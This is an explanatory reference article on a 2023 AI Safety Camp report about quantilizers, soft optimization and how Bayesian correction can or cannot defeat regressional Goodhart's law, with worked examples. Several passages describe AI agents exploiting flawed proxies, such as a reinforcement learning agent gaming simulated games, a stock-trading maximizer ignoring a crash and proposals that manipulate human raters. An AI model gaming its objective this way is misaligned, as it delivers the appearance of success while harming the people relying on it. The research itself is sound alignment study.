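# "Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart": the AI Safety Camp 2023 team report

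## The project, its authors and the quantilizers it started from

"Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart" is a June 2023 research report about a problem in designing artificial agents. Designers can rarely write down exactly what counts as a good result, so they give the agent an approximate measure, and it looks for the action that scores highest. The harder it looks, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well for the wrong reasons. The authors wanted to know whether an agent can avoid this by reasoning correctly about the errors in its measure, and what to do if it can't. One possible remedy is soft optimization, a loose family of methods that limit how hard an agent optimizes.

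Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues posted *AISC team report* on 27 June 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. The report came out of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program.

### The camp and the team

AI Safety Camp puts volunteers into small online teams. Each team has a more experienced research lead, who proposes the project, steers it and does research alongside everyone else. According to the call for applicants, *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, that year's program ran from 4 March to 18 June and expected at least ten hours a week from each member, or roughly 150 hours in total. The organizers could not promise stipends because a grant had fallen through. *AI Safety Camp 11* invited applications for a later edition, from January to April 2026.

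Fourteen teams formed in 2023, with subjects ranging from the neuroscience of human values to draft text for European AI standards. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, the organizers' overview (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023), lists one team as "Uncertainty -> Soft Optimization". Jeremy Gillen led it, and the other members were Benjamin Kolb, Simon Fischer, Juan Azcarreta Ortiz, Danilo Naiff and Cecilia Wood. The report's byline omits Wood and lists some of the other five under usernames ("benjaminko" is Kolb).

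### True utility, proxy and error

Suppose a head teacher has to choose a mathematics course for next year and wants pupils to learn as much as possible. The amount they would learn from a course is its true utility, V, which is how good a choice is by the chooser's own standard. Nobody can observe V directly, but the head teacher has the average test score from a trial of each course, which is the proxy utility, U. The difference between them is the error, E = U − V, which includes luck on the day, an easy exam paper, and marks that pupils earned through exam technique.

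Suppose course A is worth 60 points of learning but scored 75, while course B is worth 70 but scored 68. The errors are +15 and −2. Going by the scores, the head teacher picks A, expects 75 points, gets 60, and misses the better course. This would tend to happen even if the errors averaged zero across all the courses on offer, because a large positive error helps a course come top.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to overstate true utility once somebody selects actions for a high proxy value. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". People have since used the term for several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which look like this in the school:

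- Regressional: the score is learning plus noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses for noise.
- Extremal: the link between scores and learning held for ordinary courses, and it may not hold for one with scores far beyond anything seen before.
- Causal: somebody acts on the score in a way that bypasses learning, for instance by changing the marks.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own respond to the measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on scores drill their pupils on past papers.

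Fischer and colleagues formalize only the regressional variant. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this variant is unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal somewhere in the tail. Its effects can be quite mild, though. In their simplest model, where the noise follows a normal distribution, courses with higher scores are still better on average, so the head teacher was right to pick A on the available evidence and is only disappointed by the result. Selection can lead to something worse than disappointment only if the errors follow a different distribution.

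### How a quantilizer works

The standard model of an ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer, which averages the utility of each action over its possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest average. If such an agent has only a proxy for utility, it gives no weight to anything the proxy leaves out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gives the example in its announcement *New paper* of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

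The announcement was for a paper by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the institute, who had introduced an alternative, the quantilizer, in 2015. Unlike a maximizer, it needs a base distribution γ over actions, which the designer trusts to be fairly safe. For example, γ could weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by expected proxy utility and keeps the top-ranked ones whose probabilities under γ add up to q. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 1, the agent imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions to which γ gives nonzero probability.

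Quantilizers are attractive because they offer a guarantee about costs that nobody has specified. The probability that the quantilizer takes action a, written Q(a), has three cases.

1. An action below the cutoff has Q(a) = 0.
2. An action above the cutoff has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, since dividing by q is what makes the probabilities in the top fraction add up to one.
3. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the leftover probability, which is at most γ(a)/q.

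So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Now take any cost function c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of running the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling from γ. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what c is.

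Suppose γ gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a disastrous action that costs a million dollars, and all other actions cost nothing. Sampling from γ has an expected cost of $100. In the worst case, the disastrous action ranks highest on the proxy. A 0.1-quantilizer then takes it with probability 1 in 1,000, for an expected cost of $1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with probability 1 in 100, for an expected cost of $10,000. A maximizer takes it every time and loses the full million, as does a quantilizer whose q is no larger than the action's probability under γ, 1 in 10,000.

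Quantilizers also get the most proxy utility of any strategy that keeps the guarantee for all possible costs. If a strategy gave some action more probability than γ(a)/q, a cost function that put all of the cost on that action would break the guarantee, so every such strategy has to respect this cap. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under the cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

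The bound can be stated in terms of V, U and E if the cost is the amount by which the proxy overstates true utility, with understatements counted as zero. The expected true utility of a quantilizer is then at least its expected proxy utility minus 1/q times the average overstatement under γ. Lowering q raises the expected proxy utility but weakens this guarantee. If the average overstatement is 2 points, expected true utility can be up to 20 points below expected proxy utility for a 0.1-quantilizer, and up to 200 points below for a 0.01-quantilizer.

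### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor did not present this as a finished solution, and MIRI listed the main weaknesses along with the result. One is that the guarantee depends on γ. The bound is relative, so if γ is risky, 10 times its expected cost may be far too much. γ can also look safe on average only because large harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose half of ordinary actions turn out enormously good in ways the proxy doesn't capture, and the other half enormously bad. The top tenth by proxy utility might come entirely from the bad half, and the quantilizer would then choose only harmful actions, with no benefits to offset them. The cost bound would still hold, but it would be a multiple of a cost that was already huge.

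Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizers keep their guarantee. He split true performance into an explicit reward that the agent sees and an implicit reward that it doesn't, and assumed only that the human demonstrations (his version of γ) do tolerably well on the implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, quantilizers have the best guarantee available. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, every quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee, and only pure imitation keeps one. In a companion post, *When to use quantilization*, he thought the unlimited case was the appropriate model for a fully general, autonomous task, and left open whether any realistic and important task fits the case with an upper limit.

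Carey also ran small experiments in three simulated games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In one of them, a car is supposed to reach a finish line but is rewarded for being far to the right, so a maximizer stays on the right-hand hill. In all three games, the reinforcement learning agent got a high proxy score and a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it on true performance. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better in a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car game and in video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. These results are decent evidence that quantilizing is better than maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it improves on imitating people.

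The other problem Taylor admitted concerns repeated choices. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer to two decisions separately, each single action becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely. After ten decisions the factor can reach ten billion. If costs simply add up across decisions, the 1/q bound still holds for the total, but it can fail when costs depend on the combination of actions. Taylor's example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with γ a fair coin flip. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. A sequence of trades that encodes a dangerous program needs each trade to be only twice as likely as under γ, yet coin flips would almost never produce it. Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the bound, but the agent then has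 to treat everything it will ever do as a single choice.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, raises two more objections. The first is about choosing the level of risk. Raising it seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, which may happen suddenly, and the theory offers no way to estimate where that point is. The second is that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. MIRI had a partial answer, which was that a quantilizer will rarely hand decisions over to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under γ. But this again depends on γ, and if γ describes what human programmers normally do, writing an optimizer isn't bizarre.

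### What the team set out to do

Fischer and colleagues, the AI Safety Camp team, planned to start by investigating variations on Taylor's quantilizer algorithm, following an intuition that uncertainty about goals can motivate soft optimization. In January 2023, Gillen had already argued for setting q according to how reliable the proxy is, which would at least give a principled way to choose it.

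This motivation differs from Taylor's. Her bound uses no beliefs about the error and holds even for the worst possible cost function. An agent that is uncertain about its goals does have beliefs about the error, and it isn't obvious why it should hold back rather than maximize expected utility given those beliefs. The team seems to have ended up working mostly on that question. They report spending most of their time on the foundations and philosophy of agents and on toy examples of Goodhart's law. The *AISC team report* includes a reformulation of the quantilizer after the conclusion, under "Other Results". The team's discussions centered on what an agent would have to know about the true utility function for expected utility maximization to be the wrong procedure from the designer's point of view.

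## How correct beliefs about error defeat Goodhart's law

Fischer and colleagues prove that anyone who, like the head teacher, picks the option with the highest proxy value should expect some disappointment. They then prove that the disappointment averages zero if the agent knows how likely each size of error is and corrects the proxy accordingly.

### The overestimate

The team assumes that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero whatever the true utilities are. If someone picks an action before seeing any proxy values, that action's proxy value will therefore equal its true utility on average.

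This stops being true for the action with the highest proxy value, m. Let b be the action with the highest true utility, and let 𝔼 be an average over everything uncertain.

1. U(m) ≥ U(b), because no action has a higher proxy value than m.
2. 𝔼[U(b)] = 𝔼[V(b)], because the proxy is unbiased and the errors have no influence on which action is b.
3. V(b) ≥ V(m), because no action has a higher true utility than b.

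Together these give 𝔼[U(m)] ≥ 𝔼[V(b)] ≥ 𝔼[V(m)]. The proxy overstates the value of m on average if m has any chance of scoring higher than b on the proxy or having lower true utility than b.

Decision analysts already knew this result. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives the same short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. If a company chooses between three projects that are all worth zero, and its estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A company that takes that estimate at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four projects, 1.54 with ten and, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 with thirty.

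The curse is weaker if one option really is better than the others. With projects worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, attributed to an error in their simulation. The curse is also weaker if the errors are positively correlated, since an error shared by all the options doesn't affect which one is chosen.

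At least one other group found the problem independently. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a paper with much the same content, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and has had three citations in 20 years.

### The correction

An unbiased proxy can still overestimate the courses that score highly. If test scores are unbiased, courses that are truly worth 60 points score 60 on average. But the head teacher needs to know how much pupils learn, on average, from courses that *scored* 75, and this may well be less than 75 if high scores are partly luck.

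To work that out, an agent needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over true utilities before it has seen the proxy, and it needs to know how likely each error is. Fischer and colleagues call the best possible version of these beliefs the ideal belief, φ. The agent reaches φ by starting from a well-specified prior and updating it on the evidence by the rules of probability, and φ includes everything the agent knows. The team says it is "philosophically confused" about what makes a belief ideal and whether each situation has only one ideal belief. The ideal belief is clear in the simplest case, where the world draws the true utilities at random and the agent knows the odds.

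Write f(u, a) for the expected true utility of action a under φ, given that the agent has observed the proxy values u. The Bayesian agent takes the action with the highest f instead of the highest u. Call its choice k. Once the agent has seen u, its choice no longer depends on anything unknown. Across all the situations in which it would see exactly u, the true utility of k averages f(u, k), because that is how f is defined. So the forecast is right on average for every possible u, and therefore right on average overall:

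𝔼[f(U, k)] = 𝔼[V(k)].

The last step is the law of iterated expectations, by which an overall average equals the weighted average of the averages within each subgroup.

This argument doesn't require k to have the highest f. A proxy maximizer that picked m as before but used f(u, m) as its forecast would not be disappointed on average either. The reason to maximize f is that it leads to better choices. For every u, f(u, k) is at least as high as f(u, m), so the average true utility of k is at least as high as that of m. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes this argument and points out that Smith and Winkler never address the question explicitly.

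Smith and Winkler proposed the same remedy, which usually means lowering high estimates towards the prior average. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Abram Demski, whose essay the team cites, makes a similar objection to the Bayesian argument.

### An example with two actions

Suppose true utilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an action's error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the expected true utility of an action with proxy value u is u/(1 + s²).

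Action A has a proxy value of 3, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its expected true utility is 3/1.25 = 2.4. Action B has a proxy value of 5, but its error has a standard deviation of 3, so its expected true utility is only 5/10 = 0.5. A proxy maximizer takes B, expects 5 and gets 0.5 on average. The Bayesian agent takes A, expects 2.4 and gets 2.4 on average. It can still be unlucky, since there is a chance of about 3.5% that B was the better action, but it had no way of knowing that. (All of this assumes that the agent has the two standard deviations right.)

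The agent switches to A because B's proxy value is much less reliable. If both errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected true utilities would be 2.4 for A and 4 for B. The Bayesian agent would then take B, as the proxy maximizer does, but would expect a utility of 4 instead of 5.

More generally, if all actions share one prior and one error distribution, and expected V rises with U, then ranking actions by expected V gives the same order as ranking them by U. Bayesian reasoning then changes how much V we expect but not which action we choose. It can change the choice only if some proxy values are more reliable than others, as here, or if expected V stops rising with U at some point.

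### When a higher proxy value is worse

The team's toy examples with known distributions are about the second possibility. In each example, all actions have the same prior and error distribution, and the error is independent of true utility. The probability that V = v given U = u is then proportional to P(V = v) × P(E = u − v). The team used this to compute expected V by numerical integration and plotted it against u.

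The first example uses generalized normal distributions, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β). The shape parameter β sets how heavy the tails are. The normal distribution has β = 2, the Laplace distribution has β = 1 and exponential tails, and any distribution with β below 1 is heavy-tailed. The team gave V and E a standard deviation of 1 and varied their shapes. Expected V grew without limit in every case except when the error had β ≤ 1 and heavier tails than V.

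Fischer and colleagues note that this seems to agree with a theorem from the month before. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, treat optimization as selecting for actions with U above some threshold t, and ask what happens to the average V of those actions as t increases. Their theorem has three conditions:

- V and E are independent.
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. Roughly, if the sum of two such errors is huge, it's almost always because one of them is huge.
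- V has lighter tails than E by more than a linear factor. (Formally, t^p × P(V > t)/P(E > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.)

The average V of the selected actions then falls back to the average V of all actions. All that selection achieves nothing.

In a normal distribution, a value that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. Extremes become rare so quickly that a very high U most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high E. With heavy-tailed error, E is almost as likely to exceed a huge value as a slightly smaller one. An action with V = 0 is then nearly as likely to pass a very high threshold as one with V = 2, so passing it is very little evidence about V. Actions with an enormous V would also pass, but the third condition makes them too rare to matter.

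Conversely, Thomas and Kwa prove that if the error's tails are lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected actions grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang later reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm, and prove that which one holds depends on the error's tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the analysis of heavy-tailed errors to language model training.

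Laplace errors fall between the two theorems because their tails are exactly exponential. The team counts this case (β = 1) among those with Goodhart's curse, and expected V does stop growing, but it doesn't return to 0. By this reference's own calculation, if V is normal and both standard deviations are 1, expected V levels off at √2, or about 1.41. For large u, the probability density of an error of u − v is proportional to exp(√2·v), and multiplying the normal density of V by that factor moves its mean from 0 to √2. The highest proxy value is still the best choice in this case, but extra optimization adds almost nothing once expected V has levelled off. When β is below 1, the error has heavier tails than V, so expected V rises and then falls back towards 0, and an agent that takes the highest proxy value it can find may do no better than chance.

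### Errors with a random spread

In the second example, the error is normally distributed, but its standard deviation differs between actions. These standard deviations are drawn from an exponential distribution, and the agent doesn't observe them. The team tried two priors for V, one uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and one standard normal. In both cases, expected V was highest for proxy values fairly close to 0 and decayed towards 0 for very high ones. A very high proxy value is mostly a sign that the action's error has a large standard deviation, which makes the proxy value weak evidence about V.

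A check made for this reference found that the settings here differ between the text and the code. In the text, the exponential distribution has a *rate* of 0.3, so the standard deviations average 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The code passes 0.3 to a NumPy function whose argument is the *mean*, so they average 0.3. The resulting error has an overall standard deviation of about 4.7 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The printed formula for the error distribution uses the rate, but it omits the factor of 1/s from the normal density with standard deviation s. Neither problem affects the qualitative result. With either setting, the tails of the error shrink roughly like exp(−c|x|^(2/3)) for some constant c, which is slower than exponential, so the theorem applies and expected V must return to 0. The height and position of the peak depend on which setting produced the graphs.

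The team wanted a much stronger effect in the third example, so they multiplied a Laplace error with scale 0.9 by the sixth power of a random number from an exponential distribution with rate 1. This multiplier has a median of about 0.11 but a mean of 720, so most proxy values are quite accurate while a few are off by thousands. The team used the same two priors for V, and the theorem again implies that expected V returns to 0 in the tail.

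The fourth example is "Goodhart's rollercoaster", where the error has three peaks. Each error is −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random, plus heavy-tailed noise (β = 0.25) with a scale of 0.0001. True utilities are uniform. If they lie between −0.5 and 0.5 as before, a proxy value of 0.4 most likely means a true utility near 0.4 with almost no error, while a proxy value of 0.6 most likely means a true utility near −0.4 with an error near 1. Expected V therefore drops sharply between proxy values of 0.4 and 0.6, then climbs again as the proxy approaches 1.5. The team uses this example to show that regressional Goodhart can occur in the middle of the proxy's range if errors come from several sources with different averages.

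An agent with correct beliefs has no trouble with any of these curves. It takes the available action with the highest expected V, even if other actions have far higher proxy values. The agent is maximizing expected true utility as hard as it can, though from outside this might look like soft optimization.

### What if the error depends on true utility?

All four examples and the theorem assume the error is independent of true utility. This is a strong assumption, and Thomas and Kwa don't believe it holds in practice. They were thinking of people rating an AI system's research plans, where more complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to rate. Some good plans may be unusually easy to rate, such as those that come with a formal proof.

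Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, called the assumption implausible in a review of Thomas and Kwa's post. In Kosoy's view, people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fails in others. Independent noise is a poor model of such failures. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with many more artificial faces than people. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally good evidence of its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

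If the error isn't independent of true utility V, light tails no longer guarantee a good outcome. Kwa found a counterexample in which V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. If the error had that standard deviation for every action, expected V at a proxy value of U would be U/5, which grows without limit. But here the proxy is exact for the best actions, so a proxy value of 10 requires either a true utility of 10, which is 10 standard deviations from the mean, or a mediocre action with an error of about 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. Nearly all the actions with very high proxy values are therefore mediocre. Kwa thought that expected V would return to 0. This reference's own calculation gives a limit of 1, because mediocre actions with V near 1 need the smallest errors, and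 far out in a normal tail even slightly smaller errors are much more likely. Either way, expected V stops growing as U increases, which supports Kwa's main point.

Selecting for a high proxy value can make average true utility lower than no selection would, even when the proxy is unbiased, but only if the errors are dependent. Thomas and Kwa left the proof as an exercise. In their solution, true utility V has a Laplace distribution, and the proxy equals V for every action with V ≥ 0. For an action with negative V, the proxy is V plus or minus (V² − V) with equal probability, so the error still averages zero. With the plus sign, the proxy value is V². An action with a true utility of −10 thus has an even chance of a proxy value of 100, and among actions with proxy values above 100 the average true utility is about −11. That average keeps falling as the threshold rises.

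The Bayesian correction still works in this case, because the law of iterated expectations doesn't need V and E to be independent. An agent that knew about the coin flips would treat a proxy value of 100 as a warning. It would prefer a proxy value of about 3, where expected V peaks at roughly 1.4 by this reference's calculation. Kosoy's criticism therefore counts against the toy examples and the theorem as models of real proxies, but not against the team's derivation. It does make φ much harder to obtain, because the agent now also has to know how the errors vary with true utility, not just how large they tend to be, including for kinds of action that nobody has tried.

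## What happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong

The proof that Bayesian reasoning beats Goodhart's law assumes that the agent holds the ideal belief φ. Fischer and colleagues doubt that a real agent could hold this belief.

One reason is that priors are hard to specify. The team's best guess is that the prior would have to contain everything the designer knows about where the proxy might stop tracking true utility, including, as an extreme example, a rule like "don't kill people". In the school, the head teacher might know that a test score means nothing if the course's teacher saw the exam paper beforehand. An agent without that knowledge would treat the score like any other.

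Data also tend to be scarce for good actions. Designers know a lot about ordinary actions, but an agent usually has to try unfamiliar ones to do much better, and its prior then determines how far it trusts the proxy. If the prior is bad, the agent may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values after deployment. Even with a perfect prior, exact updating can take more computation than the agent has.

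The team is also unsure what makes a belief ideal. Unless the world really draws the true utilities at random, the team can only suggest that the variables should appear to the agent to come from φ, "according to some notion that is not very clear to us". This is a problem because the team defines a wrong belief by comparison with an ideal one. The numerical examples below avoid the problem by stipulating the correct odds.

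### A second-level Goodhart's law

The agent's actual belief is its estimated belief, φ̃. The team's "naive algorithm" takes the action with the highest expected true utility under φ̃. But this expected utility only approximates the expected utility under φ, so the agent is again maximizing a proxy.

In the earlier example with two actions, B had the higher proxy value (5, against 3 for A), but the standard deviation of its error was 3, against 0.5 for A. If the agent wrongly assumes 0.5 for both, it forecasts 2.4 for A and 4.0 for B, so it chooses B and gets 0.5 on average, which is 3.5 less than it forecast. An agent that uses the proxy value as its forecast makes the same bad choice and gets 4.5 less than it forecast.

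The agent would have chosen correctly if its mistake had been smaller. It prefers A as long as it thinks the standard deviation of B's error is above about 1.04, so it could underestimate the true value by almost two thirds and still choose A.

Mistaken beliefs are more dangerous when the agent has many actions to choose from. Suppose 1,000 actions all have an error standard deviation of 3. The agent knows this for 990 of them but assumes 0.5 for the other ten, which makes those ten forecasts eight times too large. By this reference's calculation, the highest of the 990 correct forecasts averages about 1.0, and the highest of the ten inflated ones about 3.9. The agent therefore picks one of the ten about 98% of the time and gets about 0.5 on average.

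The team thinks that if the agent tried to protect itself by having beliefs about how φ̃ might differ from φ, this would only lead to a third-level Goodhart's law, since those beliefs could be wrong too. Their intuition is that φ̃ is already the agent's best attempt at φ, so if another layer of beliefs improved on it, the agent must have computed φ̃ poorly.

The mathematics partly supports them. An agent that is 70% sure of one belief and 30% sure of another forecasts the weighted average of the two expected utilities, which is the same forecast it would make from a single blended belief. The extra level therefore gives the agent another φ̃, which may be better or worse than the old one. Fischer and colleagues still hope that the first level of Bayesian reasoning helps, because a method that starts from φ̃ has to "bridge less of a gap" than one that starts from the raw proxy.

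### The simulation with safe and unsafe actions

The team also simulated a case where φ and φ̃ differ. They called an action safe if its proxy and true utilities were strongly correlated under φ, and unsafe otherwise. They then sorted all actions into bins by proxy utility and plotted the average true utility in each bin.

The proxy values of the unsafe actions carried almost no information. These actions also made the curve bend downwards at extreme proxy values, which the team describes as extremal Goodhart. An agent that knew φ could avoid them. When the team used φ̃ instead, the estimates tracked φ for the safe actions, but the unsafe actions still produced a Goodhart effect.

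This problem led the team to consider soft optimizers, but they didn't run one in the simulation, so it illustrates the problem without testing the remedy. They also give no code for the simulation, unlike for the earlier examples, and don't explain how the errors in φ̃ arose, so it's hard to tell how much the result depends on the particular errors they chose.

### Can a broad prior solve the problem?

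The second-level argument comes from Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which was partly a response to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) had argued that an AI system can avoid Goodhart problems if it correctly models its designers' uncertainty and overconfidence. Demski had earlier made a similar claim about regressional Goodhart, but he retracted it in his essay.

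Demski started from the intuition that if a somewhat wrong utility function is unsafe to optimize hard, a weighted average of several such functions is probably unsafe too, because the average is also somewhat wrong. At best, it might withstand more optimization before it fails.

Forecasts are calibrated if actions with a forecast of 0.9 are worth 0.9 on average, and likewise for every other forecast. If actions with forecasts above 0.99 have turned out to be worth only 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower those forecasts, and might then prefer an action with a forecast of 0.989. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this kind of correction if the prior is wrong. Even a calibrated learner can't correct its forecasts for extreme actions that it has rarely seen.

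Bayesian methods usually get their guarantees from realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* explains that without this assumption, the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever as evidence comes in. Demski thinks the assumption is unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world and can't represent all of it.

Even if the true utility function is among the hypotheses, the agent may sacrifice it to the others. Suppose every candidate function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has an expected utility of 0.6, which beats the 0.58 of a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0.3 on the others. The agent is guaranteed to give the true function some consideration only if its weight is above one half.

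Demski accepts that this is a worst case. Plausible candidates were fitted to the same evidence, so they should agree about a lot. But they agree mainly about familiar plans, and a powerful search can explore far more unfamiliar ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes the worst case from the likely one. It proves that any misspecification in its model, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. But it describes the proxy in its proof as not particularly natural, and expects most natural proxies to be well aligned if the condition on them is strict.

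Demski's last argument is about adversaries. Game theory often recommends choosing at random when someone else can exploit a predictable choice, and quantilizers choose at random. Demski also likes that a quantilizing agent can safely optimize harder as it becomes more certain of the utility function. In the comments, Demski said the point was only that the case for maximizing expected utility is unclear, not that maximizing it is wrong.

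Armstrong replied with three points:

- Realizability is needed, but he planned to define human preferences as the output of a specified process. The correct preferences would then be among the hypotheses by definition, as long as the set was large enough.
- The agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem. It needs values that would recognize a problem as one when it came up.
- The threshold of one half applies only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential is very costly, the agent will avoid it even at a lower weight.

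The example above supports the third point. If the first plan scored −1 on the true function instead of 0, its expected utility would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the agent would reject it. But the designer has to know that the true function has this shape. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but was reluctant to make one about resources.

In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong considered rules that maximize the worst case over several utility functions. He argued that a designer with a good reason to expect such a rule to work can build that reason into a better Bayesian mixture, which can also weigh the danger against other gains. He conceded that Goodhart problems remain if the designer leaves out a key variable. A commenter objected that when an enemy places landmines to do as much damage as possible, working out the probabilities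 already involves looking for the worst case.

A commenter on the report by Fischer and colleagues was more optimistic than Demski. The commenter thought that the correctness and realizability of priors are very general problems for Bayesian methods, but that these methods often work well anyway. In the commenter's view, designers need a prior conservative enough that they can prove a limit on how bad Goodhart effects can get in realistic circumstances, and then an efficient algorithm based on that prior.

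In the two-action example, very little conservatism may be enough. Suppose the agent still thinks B's error probably has a standard deviation of 0.5, but gives some probability to a standard deviation of 3. A proxy value of 5 would be extremely surprising if the error were small, so seeing it shifts the agent strongly towards the larger figure. By this reference's calculation, an initial probability of 1 in 2,650 for the larger figure is enough to make the agent choose A. This works only because B's proxy value is suspiciously high. If the error produced ordinary-looking values, the agent would have no such clue.

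In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of roughly the kind the reader had in mind. They assume that one of the agent's theories is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Relying on the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm is always safe but may rule out nearly every action. So they multiply each theory's predicted probability of harm by the theory's plausibility, and use the theory with the highest product. In the simplest setting, with independent observations, this theory eventually predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. But the result requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability, so it doesn't remove Demski's worry about realizability.

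### From wrong beliefs to soft optimization

The team goes straight from the fact that beliefs can be wrong to an interest in soft optimizers. Taylor supplies the missing step in a separately published argument.

Let k be an upper limit on the average absolute error of the proxy under the base distribution γ, which means that Σ γ(a)|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k. With this error as the cost in Taylor's bound, a q-quantilizer's average absolute error is at most k/q. Therefore

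average true utility ≥ average proxy utility − k/q.

The proxy here can be the agent's own forecast under φ̃. The guarantee requires only a limit on the forecasts' average error for ordinary actions, which designers have data on. It holds however the agent arrived at its forecasts, even if they are biased or uncalibrated.

Suppose the average proxy utility is 0.5 when the agent imitates γ (q = 1), 0.8 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 0.95 for a 0.01-quantilizer. These figures are only illustrative. The guaranteed true utility for different values of k is then:

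| q | Average proxy utility | Guarantee if k = 0.001 | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | Guarantee if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −4.05 |

With k = 0.01, the 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee of the three. If the proxy were ten times as accurate, q = 0.01 would be the better choice, and if it were a fifth as accurate, imitation would be. Taylor proved that if the designer knows only k about the error, and some strategy can guarantee more than doing nothing, then some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy.

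A wrong k would also invalidate the guarantee, but this shouldn't lead to a third-level Goodhart's law. The designer fixes k in advance, and the agent doesn't search for actions that make k look small, so optimization doesn't magnify the mistake in the same way.

Estimating k is still laborious. If errors can't exceed 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 15,000 actions sampled from γ are enough to be 95% confident that the true average error is no more than 0.01 above the sample average. Someone would have to assess the true utility of each action. If errors can be much larger than 1, the sample may miss rare errors that are large enough to affect k. For example, an error of 100 on one action in 10,000 adds 0.01 to k, but a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including that action.

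The guarantee covers the worst case, and a soft optimizer may do better or worse than a maximizer in a typical one. This reference calculated approximate averages for the earlier example, where the agent is wrong about ten of its 1,000 actions, with γ giving each action the same probability:

| Strategy | Agent's forecast | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected utility under φ̃ | 3.9 | 0.50 |
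| 0.01-quantilizer | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Imitate γ | 0 | 0 |

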